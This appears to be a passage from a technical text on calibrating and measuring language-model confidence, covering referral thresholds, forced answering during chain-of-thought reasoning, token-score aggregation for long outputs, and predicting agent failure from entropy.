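Once the probabilities are calibrated, the costs of the possible outcomes determine when to act. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, referring the case to a person costs 1, and a right answer costs nothing. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$, so answering is cheaper than referring when

$$10(1-p) < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.9$$

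In general, the threshold is $1 - C_{\text{refer}}/C_{\text{error}}$. The cost of referral should include the reviewer's time, the delay and any mistakes the reviewer makes.

With two options, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit margin of 2.2. If the fitted temperature is 2, the required margin doubles to 4.4. An operator who skipped this correction and set the threshold at 2.2 would accept some answers that are right only 75 percent of the time, with an expected loss of 2.5 each.

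In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time on medical licensing questions, among answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time. Both models would pass the 0.9 threshold, but with the costs above, answering would on average cost less than a referral with GPT-4 (0.7) and more with GPT-3.5 (4.5).

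Some errors may also be worse than others. Suppose a model sorts patients into high and low risk, and missing a high-risk patient carries a loss of 10 while a false alarm carries a loss of 1. If $p$ is the probability of high risk, the expected loss is $10p$ for choosing "low" and $1-p$ for choosing "high", so "high" is the better choice whenever $p$ is above $1/11$, or about 0.09. A patient with a 20 percent chance of being high-risk should therefore be treated as high-risk, even though "low" is much more probable. A threshold on the top-one probability would not lead to this choice, because it doesn't depend on which error is worse.

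A threshold on calibrated probabilities lets the operator decide when to reject all the options. Operators could instead add an option such as "none of the above" and let the model decide when to choose it. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. Even their largest model chose it too rarely, and worked examples didn't fix this.

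### What an average can hide

Calibration is a property of a group of cases. A confidence of 0.8 can be correct on average even when the model is right 95 percent of the time on one topic and 65 percent on another, equally common topic. If an error costs 10 and referring a case to a person costs 1, the threshold is 0.9 and all of these cases are referred. But answering would cost only 0.5 per case on the easier topic, so half of the referrals waste money. If an error costs 4, the threshold drops to 0.75 and the model answers them all. On the harder topic, this costs 1.4 per case, more than a referral.

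A single temperature can't fix this, because it treats a given set of logits the same way on every topic. The remedy is to measure accuracy by topic and, where there are enough labels, fit a separate correction for each. The number of labels limits how finely to split the cases by topic. With 100 labelled cases, a measured accuracy of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

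Nakkiran and colleagues' argument gives some reason to expect base models to do better than this example. If a model can easily recognise a topic, lowering its confidence on that topic is an easy way to reduce the loss. Their base models were calibrated on each of the four datasets separately, though this is still a coarse division. Post-training can also undo the calibration.

A threshold can also become unreliable when the mix of topics changes. If the harder topic grows from half of the cases to 80 percent, accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 falls from 80 to 71 percent, although the model is the same. The operator can correct for this without new labels by giving more weight to the old cases from the harder topic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the two conditions for such reweighting: the relation between inputs and correct labels must stay the same, and the old cases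 must cover everything that occurs in the new ones. The correction fails for a topic missing from the labelled set.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a common type of classifier becomes almost certain on inputs far from its training data. The units in these networks output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network is made of linear pieces. Multiplying an input by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it away from the training data, and it eventually stays within one piece, where the logit margin has the form $\alpha k + b$. If $k$ is 0.5 and $b$ is zero, the margin is 1 at $\alpha = 2$ and 10 at $\alpha = 20$, and with two classes the top probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99995.

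Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, reply that this poorly represents what happens with realistic inputs. Multiplying an image's pixel values by 20 takes them outside the permitted range, which is easy to check. Softmax confidence detects ordinary images of the wrong kind, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99. Methods designed for this purpose typically raise the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

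Their explanation is that a trained network filters out everything except the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image has few of these features, so it produces smaller activations in the last layer, which shrinks the logits as a higher temperature would. The features it does have also tend to occur in unusual combinations, which places the image between classes. When confidence fails, it is mainly because the network maps some unfamiliar images to the same internal region as familiar ones. Pretraining on broader data reduces this overlap.

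Neither result transfers directly to language models. A user can't multiply a prompt by 20, and the normalisation before the last step limits the size of the final vector, so the margin can't grow without bound. Pearce and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers and concerns ranking, not calibration. A model's confidence might fall from 0.95 on familiar questions to 0.80 on unfamiliar ones, which is enough to tell them apart, but the model would still be overconfident if its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions were 0.50.

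Kadavath and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a question. After training on trivia, the model's scores were well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864. On arithmetic, the AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but calibration was poor. On a task of predicting the last word of a passage, the AUROC was 0.606 and the scores were uniformly too low. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the AUROC on last-word prediction to 0.853. The wider training also turned underconfidence into overconfidence on school mathematics, which it didn't include, so even the direction of the error on a new task was hard to predict.

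*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that confidence corrections fitted on familiar images helped when new images were slightly corrupted, but under severe changes they could leave the calibration error higher than no correction would. This can happen if a model is underconfident on familiar images and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, because the correction then raises its confidence on the unfamiliar images, where it should be lowered.

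*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested confidence scores fitted in one group of languages and used in another. The best method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that combined token probabilities with agreement between answers did well on familiar data, but it did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and used on another. The relation it had learned between probability and agreement no longer held. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) examined Mistral 7B after preference training and found that overconfidence was the main error on unfamiliar data. On that data, retraining the model for calibration corrected the error more reliably than temperature scaling did.

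A threshold therefore needs labelled cases from the setting where the model will work, and continued checks once it is in use. The operator can have a person review a random sample of the answers the model gave above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and sound calibration, at most 10 percent of those answers should be wrong on average. Sixteen or more errors in a sample of 100 would then occur by chance no more than about 4 percent of the time, so a result like that would justify collecting new labels and fitting the correction again. A person already answers the referred cases, so comparing those answers with the model's requires no extra labelling and can show that the threshold has become too strict.

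## Measuring a decision during step-by-step reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens, before they answer, so the decision position comes at the end of that text. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be B", the answer token is almost certain to be B, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### One chain or many

Researchers call one written-out course of reasoning a chain. Suppose 60 percent of a model's chains on some question lead to A and 40 percent lead to B, and each chain ends with a probability of 0.99 on its own answer and 0.01 on the other. Every single run then has an entropy of

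$$-0.99\log 0.99 - 0.01\log 0.01 = 0.056 \text{ nats}$$

The distribution across runs weights each chain's final distribution by how often the model writes that chain:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

For A this gives $0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$, and the entropy is 0.67 nats, close to that of a coin flip. This is 0.62 nats more than the entropy within a single run. The difference is uncertainty about which way the reasoning will go, and it can't be measured from a single run. If A is right, the model is wrong in 40 percent of its runs, with the same confidence as when it is right.

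Recalibration could lower 0.99 to about 0.60 for all questions of this kind, but it couldn't distinguish this question from one on which every chain leads to A. Only more runs can do that, and a few are not enough. In this example, three runs would all give the same answer 28 percent of the time, while ten would do so less than 1 percent of the time.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. When the models answered without written reasoning, the probabilities of the answer tokens were often the best guide to which answers were right. When the models reasoned first, these probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where accuracy improved. In one example, a model answered "3 inches" when the right answer was 2. Its confidence in "3 inches" rose as the reasoning converged on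 that answer and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. The share of ten runs that agreed on an answer remained a reliable guide to whether it was right.

### Interrupting the model

Counting final answers shows how often a model reaches each one, but not when. To follow an answer as it forms, researchers use forced answering:

1. Let the model write a complete chain, and save it.
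2. Cut the saved chain after each sentence or paragraph. Include a version with no reasoning at all.
3. After each cut, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer.
4. Read the probabilities of the options at the next token, and the outside probability.
5. Plot each option's probability against the position of the cut.

The wording of the answer prompt matters because the next token has to be the model's choice. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ended the prompt with an open data field named "answer", so that the letter would come next. They chose this wording because it most often made the model reply with a letter immediately.

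When answers aren't letters, different answers can again share a first token. In one competition problem from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B's final answer was 49. When its reasoning was cut off earlier, its answers included 420 and 406, which start with the same token, "4". The researchers discarded chains with such collisions, which removed about 9 percent of chains overall but 57 percent of Gemma 4's on one mathematics competition.

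The plot should show every option, because entropy alone can hide a change of answer. Here are two chains on a question with two options:

| Reasoning completed | Probability of A, first chain | Probability of A, second chain | Entropy of either chain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first chain returns to A and the second ends at B, yet their entropies are identical throughout. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) prove that this is possible. They also compared sixteen open-weight models on the same questions and found that chains with similar entropy curves could still differ in which answer was leading.

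They did not force answers, however. At each cut they let the model carry on reasoning 16 times and counted the answers it eventually gave. The two methods measure different distributions. If $c_{\le k}$ is the chain up to the cut and $c_{>k}$ a possible continuation, then

$$f_k(a) = P(a \mid x, c_{\le k}, \text{stop}), \qquad p_k(a) = \sum_{c_{>k}} P(c_{>k} \mid x, c_{\le k})\,P(a \mid x, c_{\le k}, c_{>k})$$

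Forced answering gives $f_k$, the distribution over answers if the model had to stop reasoning at point $k$, while resampling gives $p_k$, the distribution if it continued from there to the end. Before any reasoning, $p_0$ is the distribution of answers across runs, which put 0.598 on A in the earlier example. By the end of a chain, the probability of A has moved to 0.99 or 0.01.

The average of $p_{k+1}$ over all possible next steps is exactly $p_k$. Because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, the entropy of $p_k$ cannot rise on average as reasoning proceeds. A falling curve therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is going well, since reasoning that leads to a wrong answer lowers the entropy too. This rule does not apply to $f_k$.

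Resampling takes a lot of compute and gives noisy estimates. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues made a cut every 16 tokens and sampled 16 continuations at each, so a chain of 600 tokens required about 600 continuations. If A's true share at some cut is 60 percent and B has the rest, 16 continuations will show B ahead 14 percent of the time, which looks like a change in the model's decision. Requiring persistence helps, and they do this by dating a model's commitment to the first cut after which one answer keeps a share of at least 0.8 until the end.

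### How early the answer appears

Boppana and colleagues forced answers from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. They also tried to predict each model's final answer with a probe, which is a small trained classifier, and with a second language model. The probe used the model's internal activations. The second language model used only the reasoning text and named an answer if the text had indicated one.

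On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and the probe matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before the text gave it away. On one history question, the probe put more than 90 percent on option B before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between how fast forced answers and the text reader improved over the chain:

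| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the answer became available to both at about the same pace, as expected if the written steps produce it. DeepSeek-R1 fits the contrast between recall and hard reasoning almost perfectly. GPT-OSS fits it less well, so question difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

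Scalena and colleagues asked whether a model reaches its answer gradually or all at once. They forced an answer after every sentence in reasoning chains from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science questions. Every chain has a sentence that raises confidence the most, so the evidence for a sudden decision is how much larger that increase is than the others. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call this point the commitment boundary, and after it the forced answer stayed essentially fixed. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens for Gemma and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset.

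These figures cover only chains in which reasoning made a large difference, where a large jump is more likely. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain on a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. The answer can also build up slowly. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4 percent of the answers that a model eventually got right were available after its first step, and accuracy then rose gradually with each further step.

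If the reasoning after the boundary changes nothing, a system could skip it. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the boundary and stopped the model there, which cut the reasoning by up to 55 percent. They report a negligible effect on performance, but their detailed results for gpt-oss-20b show a trade-off. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39 percent of the tokens and kept 89 percent of the full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 percent of the tokens and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 percent.

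Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked at a wider range of decisions. They report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the reasoning on only 32 percent of questions, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The first figure is an average over very different tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer changed at least once | After smoothing |
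|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Four-option questions | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 80.6% | 76.5% |

Smoothing here means accepting a new answer only after it has held for several sentences. Datta and colleagues introduced it because forced answers often switched back and forth, about two to three times per chain on four-option and mathematics questions. Weighted by the number of questions, the figures average 37 percent without smoothing and 31 percent with it, so the headline figure appears to depend on smoothing. Smoothing can also remove a real correction if the model makes it in the last sentence or two. Plotting the margin is safer because it shows whether a flip was small, such as from 0.51 to 0.49, or large, such as from 0.95 to 0.05.

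Forecasts of news events changed less during reasoning than mathematics answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* forced a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model to answer before it had reasoned. The forced answer matched the most common answer from ten ordinary runs on 67 percent of the test questions, and on 64 and 56 percent of the questions in two other sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

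As in tests of rewording, the 67 percent should be compared with a baseline from repeated runs. In the same paper, single runs of a smaller 8-billion-parameter version matched that model's most common answer between 30 and 66 percent of the time, depending on the temperature. Some of the mismatch between forced and ordinary answers may therefore be run-to-run variation.

The distribution before reasoning was also useful in itself. The paper calculated its entropy over candidate answers and split the questions into thirds:

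| Entropy before reasoning | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

A simple classifier based on this entropy, the top probability and the margin was used to choose when the model should answer at once. This saved 30 to 47 percent of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The saving requires only that the early distribution predicts when reasoning will help, whether or not the model had "decided" anything.

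### Had the model already decided?

If the model's final answer has a high and stable probability from early in the reasoning, the answer may have been settled by then, and the remaining reasoning may not have affected it. Other processes could produce the same plot, so the researcher needs further measurements to rule them out.

Models seldom see a chain of reasoning cut off mid-argument and followed by a demand for an answer, so the interruption itself may affect their response. Boppana and colleagues found signs of this in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, whose forced answers predicted the final answer less well than a probe did. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the accuracy of forced answers even fell in the second half of the reasoning, when the answer should have been getting clearer.

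A forced answer can also repeat an answer stated just before it. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 90 points at which a small DeepSeek model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. They inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and switch to a wrong answer. Answers forced right after this sentence were correct only 32.2 percent of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4 percent of the time. When the model instead continued reasoning after the planted sentence, it finished with the right answer 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the sentence. The forced answers alone would have wrongly suggested that the planted sentence had changed the model's final answer in most cases.

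To check whether the interruption affects the answer, a researcher can try different answer prompts and test whether an answer forced at the end of the chain matches the one the model gives unprompted. Zhou and colleagues found that, in chains that produced an answer even without the added prompt, the prompted and unprompted answers were either both correct or both incorrect in 85.7 percent of cases. A probe avoids the interruption because it uses activations from the chain as the model wrote it.

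Even if the forced answer is accurate, later steps may check or correct it. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the model was asked what a line of Python 3 code outputs. After the model had gone through each option, the probe gave 90 percent probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and the model changed its answer. Scalena and colleagues also found that the model later abandoned many confident guesses made before the boundary, which had an average probability of 0.69.

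A check that confirms the model's answer doesn't change the plot. If a model rereads its work and finds a mistake in 5 percent of chains, the line stays flat in the other 95 percent, even though the rereading was worthwhile. *VERS* (2026) tested the value of such reasoning by treating an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically happened after about 540 tokens. Stopping at that point was less accurate than letting the model continue.

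The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a way to put a number on this. Let $\pi$ be the chance that an answer forced now is right, and $\Phi$ the chance that the answer will be right if the model continues. Stopping changes expected accuracy by

$$\pi - \Phi$$

After the planted error, this difference is $0.322 - 0.936 = -0.614$, so stopping there would have lowered accuracy by 61 percentage points. In another test, the model continued four times from each of 379 points where its forced answer was correct. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the right answer. Because every starting answer was correct, continuing could not have raised accuracy, so the 3.6-point drop measures how often reasoning spoils a right answer but not how often it corrects a wrong one.

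Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains over time to see both effects. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points because chains for easy problems finished early and dropped out of the average. Their removal lowered the average by 24.4 points, while answers in the chains that were still running improved by 20.0 points. The decline could be mistaken for harm from too much reasoning. An average trajectory is therefore misleading unless it follows a fixed group of chains.

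Scalena and colleagues also tested the later steps by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, the forced answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20 percent of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent. These results are good evidence that the earlier steps produced the answer, but weaker evidence that the later steps had no effect on it, because in the first test the model could still read the intact earlier steps.

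Finally, the forced answer may be a fresh guess. A model asked for the capital of France at any point in its reasoning will say "Paris", because it can work this out from the question on the spot. The early answer then matches the final one even if the model hadn't settled on an answer before it was forced to give one. If the model gives the same answer with the same probability when the chain is cut before any reasoning, the partial chain added nothing to the forced answer, and the plot is little evidence of when the model decided.

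A probe can also read the model's activations before the answer prompt appears. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88 percent accuracy, averaged over positions in the chain, compared with 28 percent for a probe trained on random labels. The activations therefore carried information about the answer without any interruption to the reasoning. The probe had to combine activations from the whole chain, though, and a classifier that read one token's activations at a time reached only 32 percent. At the start of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, forced answers were right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. Forcing an answer may add computation, or the probe may miss some of the information in the activations.

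Combining forced answers with resampled continuations separates cases that either method alone would confuse:

| Forced answers | Continuations | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly B | Mostly B | B is available now, and further reasoning rarely changes it |
| Mostly B | Spread out, or mostly C | B is a guess or an echo, and the outcome is still open or lies elsewhere |
| Spread out | Mostly B | The model reliably works out B, but hasn't done so yet |
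| Spread out | Spread out | Neither the current answer nor the outcome is settled |

The third case is common in arithmetic. A model may be unable to multiply two large numbers in a single step and still get the product right in every complete run, so its final answer is predictable long before the model has computed it. A probe that predicts the final answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has decided, because the probe may have picked up features of the question that determine where the reasoning will end.

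Only the first case is evidence of an early decision, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of continuations. If all 16 continuations end in B, as many as 17 percent of all possible continuations could still end in a different answer, at the 95 percent confidence level. Even hundreds of continuations ending in B would show only that the outcome is nearly fixed at that point in the text. To show that an internal representation of B fixes the outcome, a researcher would have to change that representation, for example by activation patching, let the model finish its reasoning, and see whether the final answer changes with it.

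## Scoring long answers and sequences of actions

Unlike a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer letter, a paragraph of medical advice, a program or a series of web searches has no single position where the model states its choice. To give such an output one confidence score, a researcher has to combine values from many tokens, and the method of combining them determines what the score is sensitive to.

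### Ways to combine token scores

Let $p_j$ be the probability of token $j$ in an answer of $L$ tokens, and $H_j$ the entropy at that position. The common scores are:

| Score | Formula | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_j p_j$ | Every token, and the length |
| Geometric mean | $\big(\prod_j p_j\big)^{1/L}$ | The typical token |
| Minimum | $\min_j p_j$ | The least probable token |
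| Average entropy | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_j H_j$ | The typical position |
| Maximum entropy | $\max_j H_j$ | The most uncertain position |

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly that text at temperature 1. It shrinks as the text grows, even if every token is equally probable. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.60 over 10 tokens and 0.006 over 100, while the geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases. The two scores give the same ranking for answers of the same length, because the product is the geometric mean raised to the number of tokens.

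Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but the mean can still hide a low probability on a token that matters. Suppose that in one 100-token answer about a medicine, the token that gives the dose has a probability of 0.30 and the other 99 have 0.99 each. In a second 100-token answer, every token has 0.97. The first answer has the higher mean, even though its dose token is much less probable.

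| | Uncertain dose | Evenly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean | 0.978 | 0.970 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The product and the mean both give the first answer a higher confidence score, although the model is uncertain about the dose. Only the minimum reflects that uncertainty.

The minimum token probability may be low only because the answer contains an unusual but harmless choice of word. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being such a choice, a 10-token answer contains at least one about 10 percent of the time, and a 100-token answer about 63 percent of the time. The minimum therefore also tends to fall as answers get longer.

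Bouchard and colleagues compared these scores on programs that five commercial models wrote in Python, Java and SQL, running the code to check whether it was correct. The minimum had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python, where the minimum scored 0.762 and the geometric mean 0.580. On SQL, the geometric mean was close to chance for that model (0.529) and for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.554). Maximum entropy, computed over the tokens that the interface returned, was the best token-based score in 12 of the 15 combinations.

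One wrong token can break a program, which may be why extreme values did better than averages. But the mean beat the minimum for both GPT-4o models in Python. The minimum could do worse in prose, where harmless variation is more common.

Another approach is to score only the tokens that carry content, such as the drug's name, the dose and how often to take it. Filler words then can't dilute the score, but someone has to decide which tokens count. A list of function words is a poor guide to which tokens to leave out, because it includes "not", which can reverse a recommendation.

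Once a model has written the first token of a long name, the remaining tokens often have a probability near 1. A five-token name with probabilities of 0.30, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.78, which hides the uncertainty about the first token. The product is 0.29, so it makes sense to multiply the probabilities within each name or number and then take the minimum across them. This method still misses some errors, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. A model that has named the wrong drug may go on to give that drug's usual dose with high confidence.

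### When length distorts the evaluation

To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right, and they usually use software to mark long answers when there are thousands of them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that the AUROC is misleading when the confidence score and the software's marking errors both depend on answer length.

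A common marker is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order. One version, F1, combines the matching share of the answer (precision) with the matching share of the reference (recall). Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" is just as correct, but only one of its six words matches, so its score is

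$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1}{\frac{1}{6} + 1} = 0.29$$

Many studies require at least 0.5, so they would count the second answer as wrong. That answer also has more tokens, so the product of their probabilities is probably lower. The product then appears to have detected an error that doesn't exist.

The distortion can be large. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and half of each group are right. A score that depends only on length, with shorter answers rated as more confident, has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now let the marker reject every long answer. All the answers it accepts are short, while two thirds of those it rejects are long. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is

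$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.83$$

Marking errors do less harm when they are unrelated to the confidence score. If half the answers are right and the marker mislabels a random share $\varepsilon$ of all answers, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes $0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(A - 0.5)$. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, 0.80 falls to 0.74. The AUROC of every confidence score moves towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so the ranking of the scores changes only by chance.

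Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four question-answering datasets, grading the same answers with seven methods. The ranking of the scores depended on the grading method. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive when the method measured word overlap or compared numerical representations of the texts, but ranked last when a language model graded the answers.

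Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which methods of marking answers to trust. Language models agreed most closely with the human judgements. The recommended approach is therefore to use a language model as the marker, after checking it against human judgements on each new task. The marker should be a different model from the one that supplies the confidence score, because otherwise the marks and the scores could share the same mistakes. The recall part of ROUGE-L doesn't penalise length, but when the correct answer is Paris, it gives full marks to an answer that lists Paris among several cities.

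Wrong answers may really be longer, so a score's dependence on length isn't always an artefact. Comparing answers of similar length shows whether the score adds any information beyond length. In the example above, the AUROC within each length group is 0.5, even with the faulty marker's labels for the short answers, because the score doesn't distinguish between answers in the same group.

### Entropy where reasoning goes wrong

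A score for the whole text doesn't show where the model made its mistake. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a local signal in the chains of reasoning that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for competition mathematics problems. They split each chain into steps at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid, and people checked its labels. They defined the start of an error as an invalid step that follows a valid one.

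More than 85 percent of errors began in the first 30 percent of the chain. The model then usually continued with coherent reasoning based on the mistake, which made wrong chains much longer than right ones. When the researchers aligned the chains at the point of error, average entropy per token peaked sharply at the first invalid step. Invalid steps in general also had higher entropy than valid ones ($p < 0.001$).

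Some of these errors depended on which continuation the model happened to produce. For more than 20 percent of the failed chains, at least one new continuation from the last valid step reached the right answer.

The peak does not show that entropy can detect errors in advance. The researchers started from known errors and looked at the entropy there, whereas a monitor starts from the entropy and has to infer the error. That depends on how often entropy also peaks at sound steps. Suppose 2 percent of steps begin an error, and entropy peaks at 80 percent of those steps and at 10 percent of all others. The share of peaks that mark an error is

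$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = 0.14$$

so about six alarms in seven would be false. The peak also occurs during the faulty step, not before it, so it could prompt a correction but gives no early warning.

False alarms matter less if responding to them takes little compute, and Zhu and colleagues built a correction method on this idea. When the entropy at the start of a step exceeds 90 percent of the earlier values in the chain, the software generates three short continuations. One is unprompted, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". The software keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. Once the model has used 80 percent of its 10,000-token budget, the software ends the reasoning the next time the model writes "Wait".

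With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 51.3 to 59.8 percent. Without the rule for ending the reasoning, accuracy was 53.0 percent, so entropy-triggered branching alone added only 1.7 of the 8.5 points. Much of the benefit came from that rule, which doesn't use entropy. It may have helped by making the model answer before its budget ran out.

### Predicting whether an agent will fail

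An agent's run consists of steps, each with its own tokens, so a score for the whole run has to combine the token values within each step and then combine the results across steps. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores predict failure while the agent is still working. They gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a search tool and a tool for reading web pages. The tasks came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask questions whose answers are hard to find online, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agents attempted each task eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt.

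Five scores were tested: four based on token probabilities and the confidence that the agents stated in words. Halfway through the runs, none had an average AUROC above 0.60 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and 90 percent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Classifiers trained on all five did no better than stated confidence alone. Live monitoring would be harder still, because nobody knows when a run is half over until it ends.

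After the run had finished, the token-based scores did better, but the results depended on the model. The ranges cover the three benchmarks, and a value above 0.5 means that failed runs tended to have higher entropy:

| Model | Average entropy, whole run | Average entropy, last step | Highest token entropy in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583–0.691 | 0.590–0.841 | 0.668–0.717 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.675–0.743 | 0.606–0.860 | 0.679–0.714 |
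| GLM-4.7 | 0.705–0.736 | 0.687–0.833 | 0.690–0.741 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.268–0.376 | 0.424–0.746 | 0.613–0.701 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.435–0.496 | 0.517–0.553 | 0.736–0.761 |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, higher average entropy is a sign of success rather than failure. On the Chinese benchmark, a successful run had higher average entropy than a failed one in 73 percent of pairs. A rule that stops high-entropy runs might help with GLM-4.7, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 it would mostly stop runs that were going to succeed.

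The highest token entropy is related to the outcome in the same direction for all five models. However, a longer run has more chances to produce a high value, so this score may partly measure the number of steps. Stated confidence at the last step did better than any token-based score, with an average AUROC of 0.85.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to agents abandoning one line of search for another, since confidence in a search that the agent later drops is weak evidence about the final answer. A keyword detector found at least one such switch in 86.8 percent of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. As evidence, they show that stated confidence became much more closely related to success after the last switch, on both easy and hard tasks. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of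 switching from the effect of time.

The prompt may also have contributed. In the main experiments, the agents rated how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely the task was to succeed. But the one model asked directly about the final answer showed the same pattern. Token entropy has a similar limitation, and even a distribution over actions, like the one Xu and colleagues constructed, describes only the next step.

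### The same model in different software

The software around a model can change the direction of the signal too. Such software, called a harness, decides when to call the model, runs its tools and stores its history. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, ran Gemma 4 31B on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, in three harnesses and on its own without tools. They compared average entropy per run:

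| Set-up | Entropy of wrong runs compared with right ones |
|---|---|
| No harness | Lower |
| OpenCode | Lower |
| OpenClaw | Largely overlapping |
| ZeroClaw | Higher |

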